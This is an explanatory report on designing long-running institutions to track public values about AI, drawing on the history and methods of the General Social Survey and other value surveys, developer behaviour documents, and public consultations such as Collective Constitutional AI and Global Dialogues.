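# Building standing institutions to monitor public values for AI over decades

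## Long-running social surveys and one-off consultations about AI

A value-monitoring body is a permanent organisation that measures public values at regular intervals and publishes the results. A value here is a lasting view of what matters or what is right, which shapes opinions on many questions. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one thing, such as a use of AI. Social scientists have run bodies of this kind since the early 1970s to track values on religion, race relations, family life and trust. AI developers and regulators now ask for the public's views too, but mostly through one-off exercises, and a single exercise cannot show whether opinion is changing. The older surveys are the best available evidence on how to build a lasting body for AI.

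### How a few thousand people can describe a country

The General Social Survey (GSS) can describe the adult population of the United States from about 3,000 interviews because it selects people at random. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so the likely size of the error can be calculated. If a share $p$ of a simple random sample of $n$ people gives some answer, then 95 times in 100 the true share in the population will be within about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of $p$. For an evenly split question, that is 2.5 percentage points with 1,500 people and 1.8 points with 3,000. The formula does not include the size of the country, so Norway needs about as many interviews as the United States. Real surveys are somewhat less precise, partly because they cluster interviews in a limited number of places to save travel.

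Drawing such a sample is laborious. Tom Smith, the survey's longtime director, described the process to the University of Chicago Magazine when the GSS was about forty years old. Staff at NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs the survey, divide cities and counties into 400 sections, draw addresses at random, and then draw one adult at each address. The interviewer may talk only to that adult, because accepting whoever is home would over-represent people who are easy to find. Smith described the principle as giving every adult an equal chance of selection, though strictly the chances only have to be known. Once NORC has drawn an address, a person living alone there is certain to be picked, while one of four adults has a one in four chance, so analysts can give more weight to the answer from the larger household.

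According to the chronology in the National Science Foundation's *The General Social Survey (GSS) The Next Decade and Beyond* (2007), interviewers in the first three rounds of the GSS went to sampled blocks but filled quotas there, which left them some choice over whom to approach. Full probability sampling began in 1975.

Some people selected at random do not respond, so pollsters also adjust their results afterwards. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a typical adjustment, in which the pollsters weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting of this kind corrects only for the characteristics it includes. If people who distrust AI refuse more often than others who match them on those characteristics, the published figure will still overstate trust in AI. This error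 is called nonresponse bias, and a larger sample does not remove it.

Survey results also depend on whom the surveyors try to reach. Until 2006, NORC conducted the GSS only in English. The National Science Foundation noted that when NORC added Spanish, Hispanic respondents as a group proved notably less assimilated than the English-only samples had suggested. For more than thirty years, the survey had described a somewhat different population from the one its users probably had in mind.

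### Measuring change

In a repeated cross-section, surveyors ask a new sample of people the same questions in each wave, or round of data collection, while in a panel they return to the same people. Marsden, Smith and Hout (2020), in *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century*, call the repeated cross-section optimal for following change in a population as a whole, and the General Social Survey (GSS) has used it from the start.

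An unchanging average can hide considerable change, though. Job satisfaction in the United States has stayed largely level because less satisfied generations replaced more satisfied ones while people within each generation grew more satisfied. Researchers call this turnover of generations cohort replacement, and it can shift a country's average view even if nobody changes their mind. Analysts can separate the generations in a repeated cross-section by sorting respondents by year of birth, but only a panel shows which individuals changed. Panels, however, shrink over time. When NORC added one to the GSS in 2006, it planned for 2,000 people chosen for reinterview to yield 1,500 interviews after two years and 1,200 after four. The panel component ended in 2014.

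A survey's mode is the way it collects answers, whether face to face, by telephone, on the web or on paper. People answer an interviewer somewhat differently from a web form, so a change of mode can look like a change of opinion. Between 2018 and 2021 the share of GSS respondents who called themselves "very happy" fell from 31% to 19%, according to a Wall Street Journal report that NORC's *About the GSS* reproduces. The pandemic may well have made Americans less happy, but it also forced NORC to move from face-to-face interviews to the web, so the two effects are hard to separate.

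Long-running social surveys have a core of questions that interviewers repeat word for word in wave after wave, and modules that they ask once or occasionally. Smith's motto for the core was "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." In 2007 the General Social Survey (GSS) interview took 90 minutes, with 45 for the core, 15 for a module shared with surveys in other countries, and 30 for modules with outside sponsors. Even at that length, the staff had to remove an old core question to add a new one.

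### Four surveys that have lasted

The General Social Survey (GSS) began as a response to researchers' limited access to survey data. In the 1960s, a scholar with the money for a national survey would typically keep the results for two or three years, write a book, and perhaps release the data afterwards. James A. Davis, a sociologist who became NORC's director in 1971, wanted a programme that would give every researcher usable data without a grant, which he later described as "sort of a primitive socialism". He first called it the 20 questions project.

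Davis's proposal to the National Science Foundation, "Twenty-Some Questions", was small. Marsden and colleagues count 25 background characteristics, such as education, race and marital status, and nine attitude items on matters like race relations, happiness and trust in other people. Davis wanted to take all of them from earlier national surveys, so that researchers could look at trends immediately, and to include them in a continuing survey that also covered other topics. A graduate student, Kathleen Schwartzman, spent nearly a year searching old questionnaires for items worth repeating.

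The first wave of the GSS ran in 1972, funded by the National Science Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation. The early waves included many more than the 34 items Davis had asked for, and by 1977 the GSS was a stand-alone survey. NORC's *50 Years of the General Social Survey* recounts that the survey ran almost every year until 1994 and has run every second year since. Tighter funding forced the change, and the target sample doubled from 1,500 to 3,000 at the same time. NORC collected answers for the 2024 wave through interviewers and web questionnaires between April and December 2024, according to its *America's Social Mirror* (2025).

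A sponsor who judged the GSS on its first decade would have seen a modest teaching and research tool, because most of its use came later. Peter Marsden, who saw the first year's data as an undergraduate in 1973 and later became one of the survey's principal investigators, remembered that people got "a glimmer of what could happen if this went on" only in the 1980s. Researchers added about 200 documented uses a year in the late 1980s and more than 600 a year by 2003. By August 2019 the project had confirmed over 32,000 uses, including some 14,000 journal articles and 7,500 books.

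Academics established the European Social Survey (ESS) in 2001, thirty years after Davis's proposal, and could draw on his example. Its first round covered 22 nations, as the European Social Survey (2004) reported to the European Commission. Every two years it draws new probability samples, now in more than thirty nations, for a total of up to 40,000 interviews. Its questionnaire is divided like that of the GSS. Finna's *ESS (European Social Survey)*, a Finnish catalogue entry, describes a relatively constant core and two or three rotating modules. Since 2013 the ESS has been a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form in European Union law that lets states run a research facility together. Its headquarters are at City St George's, University of London, according to the European Social Survey's *About ESS*. For two decades the ESS normally interviewed people face to face.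 It is now moving to web and paper questionnaires that people fill in themselves, and *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes how researchers shortened its best-known set of value questions for this change.

The European Values Study is older and runs much less often. An informal group of academics planned it in the late 1970s, around the time of the first elections to the European Parliament. They wanted to know whether Europeans shared common values and whether Christian values still pervaded European life. According to the European Values Study's *About EVS*, interviewers worked in ten European countries in 1981, and national teams have repeated the survey every nine years under what is now a foundation. Coverage had grown to 47 countries and regions by 2008, then fell to 37 in 2017. The first country began fieldwork for the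 sixth wave in December 2025, according to the outline in the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, and others have followed during 2026.

The World Values Survey grew out of interest on other continents in the 1981 European study (Pehkonen and Kääriäinen, 2014). An association based in Stockholm coordinates it. Waves have come at irregular intervals of several years, and the eighth started in January 2024. The whole series has covered more than 120 countries, and the organizers hope to include over 80 in the current wave (World Values Survey, 2025). The survey relies heavily on volunteers. A researcher who takes on a country must raise the money for the fieldwork, and in return may add up to 40 questions and gets the new data before the public does. This is a milder version of the privilege Davis had set out to abolish.

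The two values surveys remain separate organisations but share questions, and in 2026 they are collecting data jointly in Europe. In Britain one academic team is running both surveys in the same year, so around 5,500 people will answer the shared questions, according to King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026).

### What developers write down about behaviour

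A behaviour document is a developer's written statement of how its AI models should act. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. A few hard rules hold whatever a user or developer asks, so a model should refuse to help someone build a bomb. Users can change a larger set of defaults, which cover matters such as tone. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have and why. Anthropic uses the text in training, and Claude models use it to generate further training material.

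OpenAI writes its document mainly for human readers, while Anthropic writes its document mainly for Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that OpenAI's text sets out principles and rules of action and that Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

Writing rules for a model's behavior involves choices that technical skill cannot settle. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. It considers a plain business plan correct and a reply that opens with the ethics of selling tobacco a violation. Many people would agree with that, and many would not. OpenAI accepts that making the model more intelligent will not resolve this, because people do not all mean the same thing by "helpful and safe". Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the October 2026 revision, in which OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and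 being curious as "style guidance". He thinks they were never a matter of style.

Knowledge of public values could help a developer set defaults. A default applies to people who have given no instruction, so it helps to know what most of them would expect. Where the public is deeply split, a developer might do better to let each user choose than to set one answer for everybody. A company doesn't have to follow the majority, and at OpenAI a broad group of staff approves the final text.

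AI companies currently learn about public values through a mix of methods. OpenAI draws on feedback forms, published criticism and some efforts to gather democratic input, and Anthropic has consulted outside experts. Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026). That sample is far larger than the General Social Survey's, but it excluded people who do not use Claude. A probability sample of 1,500 would be a better guide to the views of any one country's public.

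### Fast models, slow attitudes

OpenAI tries to write the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of how its models currently behave, and parts of it quickly go out of date. For example, earlier models had to be told to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer ones learn to do this in training. In March 2026 OpenAI published a long explanation of how it put the document together. By 29 October it had reorganised the guidance around five values, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. By contrast, the General Social Survey runs every two years and the European Values Study every nine. ChatGPT was released after the European study's 2017 wave and was three years old when the next wave began.

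The slow timetable has done little harm for most of what these surveys measure. "There's very little meaningful change that happens on a year-to-year basis," Smith told the University of Chicago Magazine. Mark Chaves, a sociologist of religion who chaired the survey's board, said that the decline in Americans' traditional religious belief was so gradual that ten or twenty years of data did not quite reveal it. Marsden and colleagues also find that most change in the GSS is gradual, though views on a few subjects, such as homosexuality and legalising marijuana, have changed relatively quickly.

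However, most people had views on religion, sex and race long before a survey asked about them. Attitudes to a technology that many people first used a few years ago could easily change faster, and nobody has a fifty-year series to check this. The wording of questions can also go out of date before opinion changes. GSS staff had to drop their early-2000s questions about the internet because the vocabulary had aged. In one question, "Blackberry" had been the only example that conveyed the meaning to respondents. Smith held back from asking about social media at all, pointing out that if the staff had seized on the first big example, they would have been asking about MySpace.

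## Deciding what the body is for

A body that monitors public values for AI could describe how those values change, advise on particular decisions, or check whether AI systems behave as the public wants. Its founders will probably want to promise all three, but these jobs need different timetables, samples and degrees of authority, so a design that suits one can work badly for another.

If the body's job is to describe public values over time, a repeated cross-sectional survey suits it, and a wave every year or two is enough for most values. The sample has to include people who have never used AI and take no interest in it, because they are part of the public too. A body that only describes needs no power over developers. It may be better off without any, since people have little reason to pressure it if its results bind no one.

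Advice has to arrive before the decision. A developer deciding how far an AI agent may act alone, for example in making purchases for a user, can't wait two years for the next survey wave, and the core questions probably don't cover the issue. Participants also need to understand the choice, so organisers give them information and time to discuss it. By the end they know more than the public they came from and may no longer agree with it. The right sample depends on whom the decision affects, which could be one country or the users of one product. Advice is of little use unless someone with the power to decide has agreed to consider it.

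Checking models against public wishes has to keep pace with new releases. The body turns those wishes into test cases, runs each model on them and publishes the scores. It needs access to the models and a sample large enough to show what smaller groups want, since a model can suit most people and still serve a minority badly. This job also needs the most authority. A developer can ignore a report on American values, but if its model gets a published failing score, it has a motive to dispute the test, the sample and the body's right to set either.

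### A constitution drafted by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that consults the public about AI, asked 1,002 American adults to help draft a chatbot's constitution, Anthropic's form of behaviour document. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers recruited participants to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, because people in the pilots had been confused without them, and normally required each participant to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

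Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that the technology could not meet, which left 275 statements. To choose among these, the researchers did not simply count votes. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. For each statement $s$, the researchers multiplied together the shares of each group $g$ that agreed, a measure known as group-aware consensus:

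$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, its score would be 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. The groups had 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid entries, so about 79% of all participants would have agreed with the statement, but it would still have fallen below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off only so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95. They matched the number to make training less likely to go wrong.

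Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, published in October 2023, reports that the two constitutions shared about half of their concepts and values. The public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less stereotyping on a test covering nine social dimensions. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so they could not tell participants whether the model did what the participants had asked for.

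The exercise worked well as advice because it produced a text that a company could train on, but it would have worked badly as a description of public values. Anthropic admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, which probably excluded a large share of adults. The consensus rule also discarded statements on which the two groups disagreed, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A body that tracks values would want to keep those questions and ask them repeatedly, to see how a country divides on them and whether the division grows, but the exercise seems to have had no second round.

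### From single assemblies to Global Dialogues

The draft constitution was one of several consultations that the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023, and its *Alignment Assemblies* lists a different partner and question for most of them. OpenAI wanted a ranking of the risks that most worried the American public, to inform its tests and its criteria for releasing models. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked how government policy should respond to generative AI. Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences, asked how it should respond when developers train AI on works under those licences. The Project looked for what it calls committed audiences, organisations that promise in advance to take the results into account. That is a sensible condition for advice, but the four partners asked different questions, so the results can't show a trend in public values.

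The Collective Intelligence Project launched Global Dialogues in February 2025, after a pilot, as an attempt at a permanent body. Every other month, about 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions and responding to one another's views online. The Project's *Global Dialogues* sets out a design that covers all three jobs. Some questions recur in every round to show trends, partners can add their own, whole rounds can address a single decision, and other people can build tests of AI models on the open data. The sixth round, for example, was about AI agents. According to the Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, its findings went to a forum that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had convened with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and others.

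The rounds are frequent enough to inform advice but too small to track change. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, examined seven of them on the Project's behalf and found that participants match the world's population poorly when country, gender and age are combined. Weighting can correct for this, but heavy weighting reduces precision. Hadfield calculates that an average round of 1,075 people is only as precise as a random sample of about 189. The formula for a simple random sample then gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on an evenly split question, and a change between two rounds would have to reach about 10 points for analysts to distinguish it from chance. The World Values Survey averages about 57,600 interviews a wave, equivalent to a random sample of about 5,700 on the same measure, although it covers fewer countries.

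Even these figures assume that online volunteers answer like other people of the same country, gender and age, which seems doubtful for some subjects. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, but people who take part in online research probably use AI more than their neighbours do.

The Collective Intelligence Project's publications also give conflicting figures. In its index report for 2025, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, while 37% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. *Democracy and AI*, its review of the same year, gives 58% as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions than local representatives. The review counts over 10,000 participants in six dialogues and the index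 report more than 6,000 in seven, while the sizes Hadfield lists for seven rounds add up to about 7,500. These differences may have innocent explanations, such as different rounds or ways of counting. But a body that hopes people will still trust its trend lines in thirty years has to publish one figure for each question and say where it came from.

To check AI models against public priorities, the Project runs Weval, a platform that turns those priorities into tests. In one case, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the United States worked out what political bias in a chatbot would look like. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with over 70% agreement across the political groups. The Project wants governments and developers to use such tests when they buy or release models, and hopes to have a standing system by 2027. It names Anthropic, OpenAI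 and Mistral among its organisational partners, which helps it be heard as an adviser to developers but would be awkward if it had to inspect them. Its plans for 2026 included panels and an annual index of trust and expectations, which would both make it more like the older surveys.

### Trackers of attitudes to AI

Governments, academics and polling companies have asked about AI for longer than developers have, but they have seldom repeated the same wording. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. They drew on a new database, AI SHARE, which then held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Yet they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. The closest equivalents elsewhere were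 a German project called MeMo:KI and several British government series, including the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker. They also found that researchers word their questions too differently for the results to be combined afterwards. For instance, people give different answers about automation depending on whether the question refers to the next five years or to their lifetime.

Where pollsters did repeat a question, the trends differed. In Britain, the share of adults fairly or very worried about automation of their own type of work rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025. Yet 73% of Americans said in January 2023 that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, almost the same share as in April 2015. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

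It has hardly moved since. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a recent survey by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, in which 52% again chose that answer. The polling company Ipsos has run a survey in 32 countries for five years and sees the same pattern. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that attitudes have shifted little since a jump between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT appeared.

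This history is useful for deciding how often to run a survey. An annual survey dates the jump in concern to within a year. A survey every nine years would have shown that concern had risen, but given little indication of when or why. If a survey had run every other month after 2023, most of its budget would have gone to measuring concern while it stayed flat, and with samples as small as those of Global Dialogues, sampling error would have made concern appear to fluctuate.

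The shortage that Dreksler and colleagues described has eased since April 2025. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and Pew's next international survey covered 37. Gallup has added AI to its World Poll, which runs in over 140 countries, and asks whether people have heard of AI to track awareness over time. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first wave of its Public Record, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% feared job losses from AI and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Anthropic has also started a monthly survey about AI's economic effects, using its own AI interviewer.

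More surveys have not produced consistent results, though. Two reports on 37-country surveys came out within a week of each other in September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented Pew's finding that people were pessimistic about jobs and economic inequality. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), written for Gallup, reported that optimism outweighed concern, though people in Western countries were very worried. Both can be true, because someone may expect AI to destroy jobs and still welcome it overall. Roser compared five surveys of Americans and found a negative majority in each, though its size varied with the wording. In October, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reported that half of Americans consider AI a critical threat to their country's vital interests.

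Most of these series measure attitudes, such as excitement or worry. They reveal little about what people think a model should do when two good aims conflict, which is what a behaviour document has to specify. None of the international series on AI is much older than ChatGPT, and each depends on an organisation that can drop it when interest fades.

### The case for giving public opinion authority

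So far the public has only informed decisions about AI. People who think measured opinion should also constrain those decisions usually appeal first to legitimacy. In the polls that Dreksler and colleagues gathered, 82% of American voters agreed in July 2023 that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate the industry themselves. In Britain, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. If people trust neither companies nor governments to set the rules alone, rules that ordinary people helped to shape might have more support.

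Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) make a more ambitious argument in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They start from the belief that humanity should choose its own future. Any powerful system, whether a government or an AI, works towards some range of futures, so whoever sets the aims of all such systems in effect chooses the future for everybody. They argue that humanity must therefore set those aims. They define the will of humanity as everyone's considered preferences about possible futures, and suggest storing it as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future.

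Getting from the table to a decision is difficult because it requires a rule for combining people's views. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this but take no firm position on which rule is right. In the example from the constitution exercise, a statement with 79% support wins under majority rule but loses under group-aware consensus. Because the rule can change the result, someone has to choose it before the public can be said to have made a decision.

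The table also reflects views at one point in time, which is the best argument for a permanent body. Consent to a rule goes out of date when norms or technology change. In 2023 the moderators deleted the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. AI agents that can send messages can do so, and whether they should is now a serious question. The views of those 1,002 people can't answer it, because the organisers removed the question.

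### Majorities, minorities and uninformed answers

A majority view is not right just because most people hold it. A model that followed the American majority's view of homosexuality from the early 1970s would offend most of the public today. Huang and colleagues answer this objection with an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Because people disagree about which moral theory is true, he argues, developers should look for principles widely held to be fair, using a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. Someone who loses under such a procedure may still accept the outcome. This reply is good but incomplete, because it does not help a person whom the fair procedure has harmed.

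This is why most proposals put some rights beyond the reach of opinion. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and OpenAI has a few hard rules. A value-monitoring body could ask people what they think of such limits without letting poll results change them. However, someone other than the public then has to set the limits, and the more they cover, the less there is for the public to decide. Supporters and opponents of public authority are often disagreeing about how much should be left to the public.

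*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the 2023 exercise as a step towards more democratic alignment but objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, since group-aware consensus let 386 people block something that 708 others wanted. But it protects only the groups that the software identifies. Polis found two, based on how people voted across all the statements. A minority of 30 people in 1,000 who mostly vote like everyone else would be placed in one of those groups, and could all reject a statement about themselves while barely changing its score.

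The same problem recurs between countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI more than people in advanced ones, even after allowing for age and education. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* finds that people in China and India are often more optimistic than Americans or the British. A world survey that gives every person equal weight will therefore show more optimism than one that gives every country equal weight. Hadfield's index weights people equally, though he accepts that a survey on AI governance might reasonably give more weight to countries with more AI capability or regulatory influence. Sampling theory can't settle which public is the right one, so a body has to name its public before it collects any data.

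Another objection is that many people know too little about AI for their answers to mean much. Anthropic's pilots support this, since participants unfamiliar with AI submitted statements that had nothing to do with the subject. Organisers can screen such people out, as Anthropic did, or inform them first, as citizens' assemblies and Global Dialogues try to do. Both remedies change the results, sometimes in unpredictable directions. GovAI reports that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about certain risks. It would be safer to ask the main sample without preparation, give a smaller random part of it information and time to think, and publish both sets of answers. Readers could then see what the public thinks and how much those views change with information and thought.

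Unlike a single consultation, new figures every two months may also lead a developer to keep adjusting its models to them. Each adjustment will look like responsiveness, but the flat line since 2023 suggests that many of the changes in the figures would be due to chance. The developer could guard against this by acting only on changes that persist over several waves and by giving more weight to values than to attitudes. It would then respond slowly to a real shift, such as the one that followed ChatGPT, but it could hold an extra consultation when something on that scale happens.

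### Reflection instead of current opinion

Some researchers argue that because people's present views may be mistaken, developers should align AI to a process for arriving at better views instead of to their current opinions. An AI might be told to do what its users would choose if they had a very long time to think, or told to consider many possible outcomes and pick the best for society. People who disagree about a moral question might still agree on a process for resolving it, and future generations would not have to live with this generation's errors.

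Before ChatGPT came out, researchers tested whether ordinary people would accept this. They asked 1,000 Americans about three imaginary systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot that companies or individuals could buy as an employee. For each system, respondents rated five sources of instructions: the wishes of the company that made it, the preferences of a wide range of people the AI would ask, the values of its users, what those users would do after long thought, and the AI's own judgement of the best outcome for society. Some questions were about how developers should design the system, and others were about how far respondents would trust it.

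The company's wishes did badly in every scenario, especially on trust. The users' own values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser, where one person's values would affect everybody else. Options that involved reflection generally beat those that did not, and the best outcome for society ranked first across the scenarios. That put it ahead of asking a wide range of people what they prefer, which is the option closest to what a value-monitoring body does.

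That result is weaker than it looks. The questions described the assistant and the government adviser as extremely wise and smarter than the smartest people, and the robot as much smarter than humans. Anyone who accepts such a description has some reason to defer to the system's judgement. Few people would object to the best outcome for society when it is left undefined, and support might fall once the AI reached a conclusion that people disliked. Participants in the first four trial runs also misunderstood what kind of AI the researchers meant, and only the fifth version of the text worked.

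It is also somewhat circular to rely on a poll to show that AI should not follow polls. If the poll's result counts, current opinion already has some authority, and people may later withdraw their support for reflection as easily as they gave it. Developers who adopted the proposal would still have to ask people repeatedly to learn whether they accepted the models' conclusions and whether that acceptance lasted.

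## Choosing what to measure

A value-monitoring body can ask people about their general values, about their attitudes to AI, or about what an AI should do in a particular situation. Researchers have mostly asked about attitudes, and often about AI as a whole. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies, and the largest group (99) dealt with AI in general. They found that people are more supportive where AI seems to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, than where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. Someone asked about AI in general has to think of some use for it, and the next respondent may well think of a different one.

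### One subject at three levels

Suppose the body wants to know whether an AI should withhold information for a user's own good. It could write a question at each level. The lifetimes in the table are guesses.

| Level | Possible question | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|
| General value | Do people have a right to the truth about their own situation, even when it will distress them? | Many decades |
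| Attitude to AI | Would it be good or bad if AI systems held back information that might harm the person asking? | Perhaps ten years |
| Judgement of behaviour | A woman with cancer asks an AI system how her treatment works. She has not asked about her chances, which are poor. Should the AI tell her, ask whether she wants to know, or answer only what she asked? | A few years if it depends on current products, much longer if it does not |

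The question about values would have made sense in 1972, but a developer can't write a rule from the answers, because many people who believe in a right to the truth would still want a doctor to choose when to tell it. Answers to the attitude question depend on what "AI systems" brings to mind, which will change even if the wording stays the same. The question about the woman with cancer gives a developer something close to a default for its behaviour document.

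A survey question about how candid an AI adviser should be with a patient need not date quickly, because doctors and patients faced the same situation long before computers. The monitoring body could describe the adviser as a doctor to a random half of the sample and as an AI to the rest. If the two halves answered differently, people would be holding AI to a different standard. If both halves' answers shifted in the same way over twenty years, the public would have changed its mind about candour in general.

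Answers to general questions are a poor guide to answers about specific uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI, using scales from 1 to 7. Americans agreed strongly, with an average of 6.05, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. But they gave an average rating of 4.31, slightly on the "appropriate" side of the midpoint, to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since an enemy unit could be an uncrewed drone. Still, a government that had seen only the first answer would conclude that Americans reject such a weapon. The survey also found that people who see AI as risky were more supportive of military uses, although the researchers had expected them to be less supportive.

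### Whether values can stand in for views of AI

If general values predicted views of AI well, the body could rely on the older surveys and ask little about AI itself. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) provides a good test of this. It uses provisional data from the current wave of the World Values Survey, in which 40,960 people in 24 countries answered a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven profiles by values and social position, without using the AI question, and then compared views of AI across the profiles.

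Among people who gave an opinion, the favourable share ranged from 49.1% in a profile of religious social traditionalists to 62.2% in a profile of secular individualists. But three other religious profiles were above 60%, and one of the most secular was below average at 54.1%. Profile membership accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual answers. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because when a question has only two answers, even groups 13 points apart leave nearly all the variation inside each group. A 13-point gap would interest pollsters, though it isn't enough to predict what a given person thinks.

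Optimism about science and technology was the only value that predicted views of AI almost everywhere. The study's full statistical model ranked a random favourable respondent above a random unfavourable one about 77% of the time, and about 75% of the time without the science question. But the group of countries with the least optimism about science (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the highest share of favourable respondents, at 65.7%. The body should therefore include a question on science to help interpret the results, but it still has to ask about AI directly.

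### One word, several demands

Asking people directly what they want from AI is harder than it looks because they use the same words for different wishes. PRISM is a dataset of survey answers and AI conversations from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. One question asked them to describe, in two to five sentences in their own words, how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of answers, and no other value reached 25%.

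Most of the people who wanted truthfulness asked only for facts or accuracy. Those who were more specific disagreed. Some wanted the AI to gather all sides so they could decide for themselves, some wanted the consensus of experts or reliable sources, and others wanted unpopular truths without what they regarded as censorship. A model that always followed expert consensus would please some of these people and anger others. If a pollster asked whether AI should be truthful, nearly everyone would presumably say yes, and the developer would not learn which kind of truthfulness to build.

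People disagreed openly about other subjects. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails (limits on what the AI will say or do), 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many participants attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user requests it. Many who had mixed feelings about guardrails wanted to be able to override them after a warning. A yes-or-no question would miss these conditions, so the answer options should include "unless the user asks".

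The percentages are uncertain. Participants wrote whatever came to mind, and those who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The question also suggested that an AI might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, which may have prompted some of the conditions. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These problems cast little doubt on the finding that people mean different things by truth.

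A developer who watches which responses users choose, instead of asking them questions, may be misled, because people can't choose the accurate answer if they don't know which one it is. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases, which illustrate the problem but prove little, the user had picked the response with the most mistakes.

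### What survives a change of wording

Roser's comparison of five American surveys from 2026 is useful because all five used probability samples and published their full question wording. Negative views led in all five, whether respondents compared excitement with concern or good with harm, so a monitoring institution could report this finding with some confidence.

The size of the gap varied much more. Pew and Gallup each found 9% on the positive side, while Quinnipiac University found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected the reverse. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 17% expected a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one. The ratio of negative to positive answers therefore ranged from about 1.6 to one to more than five to one, and whether most Americans are negative depends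 on the question. Much of this variation comes from the middle answer, which 37% chose in Pew's survey. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority called AI's impact on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Survey method and timing may also have contributed, since Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone in March and the others surveyed people online later in the year.

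Trends depend on the question too. In Pew Research Center's series, concern has stayed almost flat since 2023, but in the series from Gallup and Bentley University, attitudes improved for two years and then worsened. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in one year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Someone who followed only one of these series would misjudge how settled opinion is. The body should ask at least two differently worded questions on any topic where it plans to report a trend.

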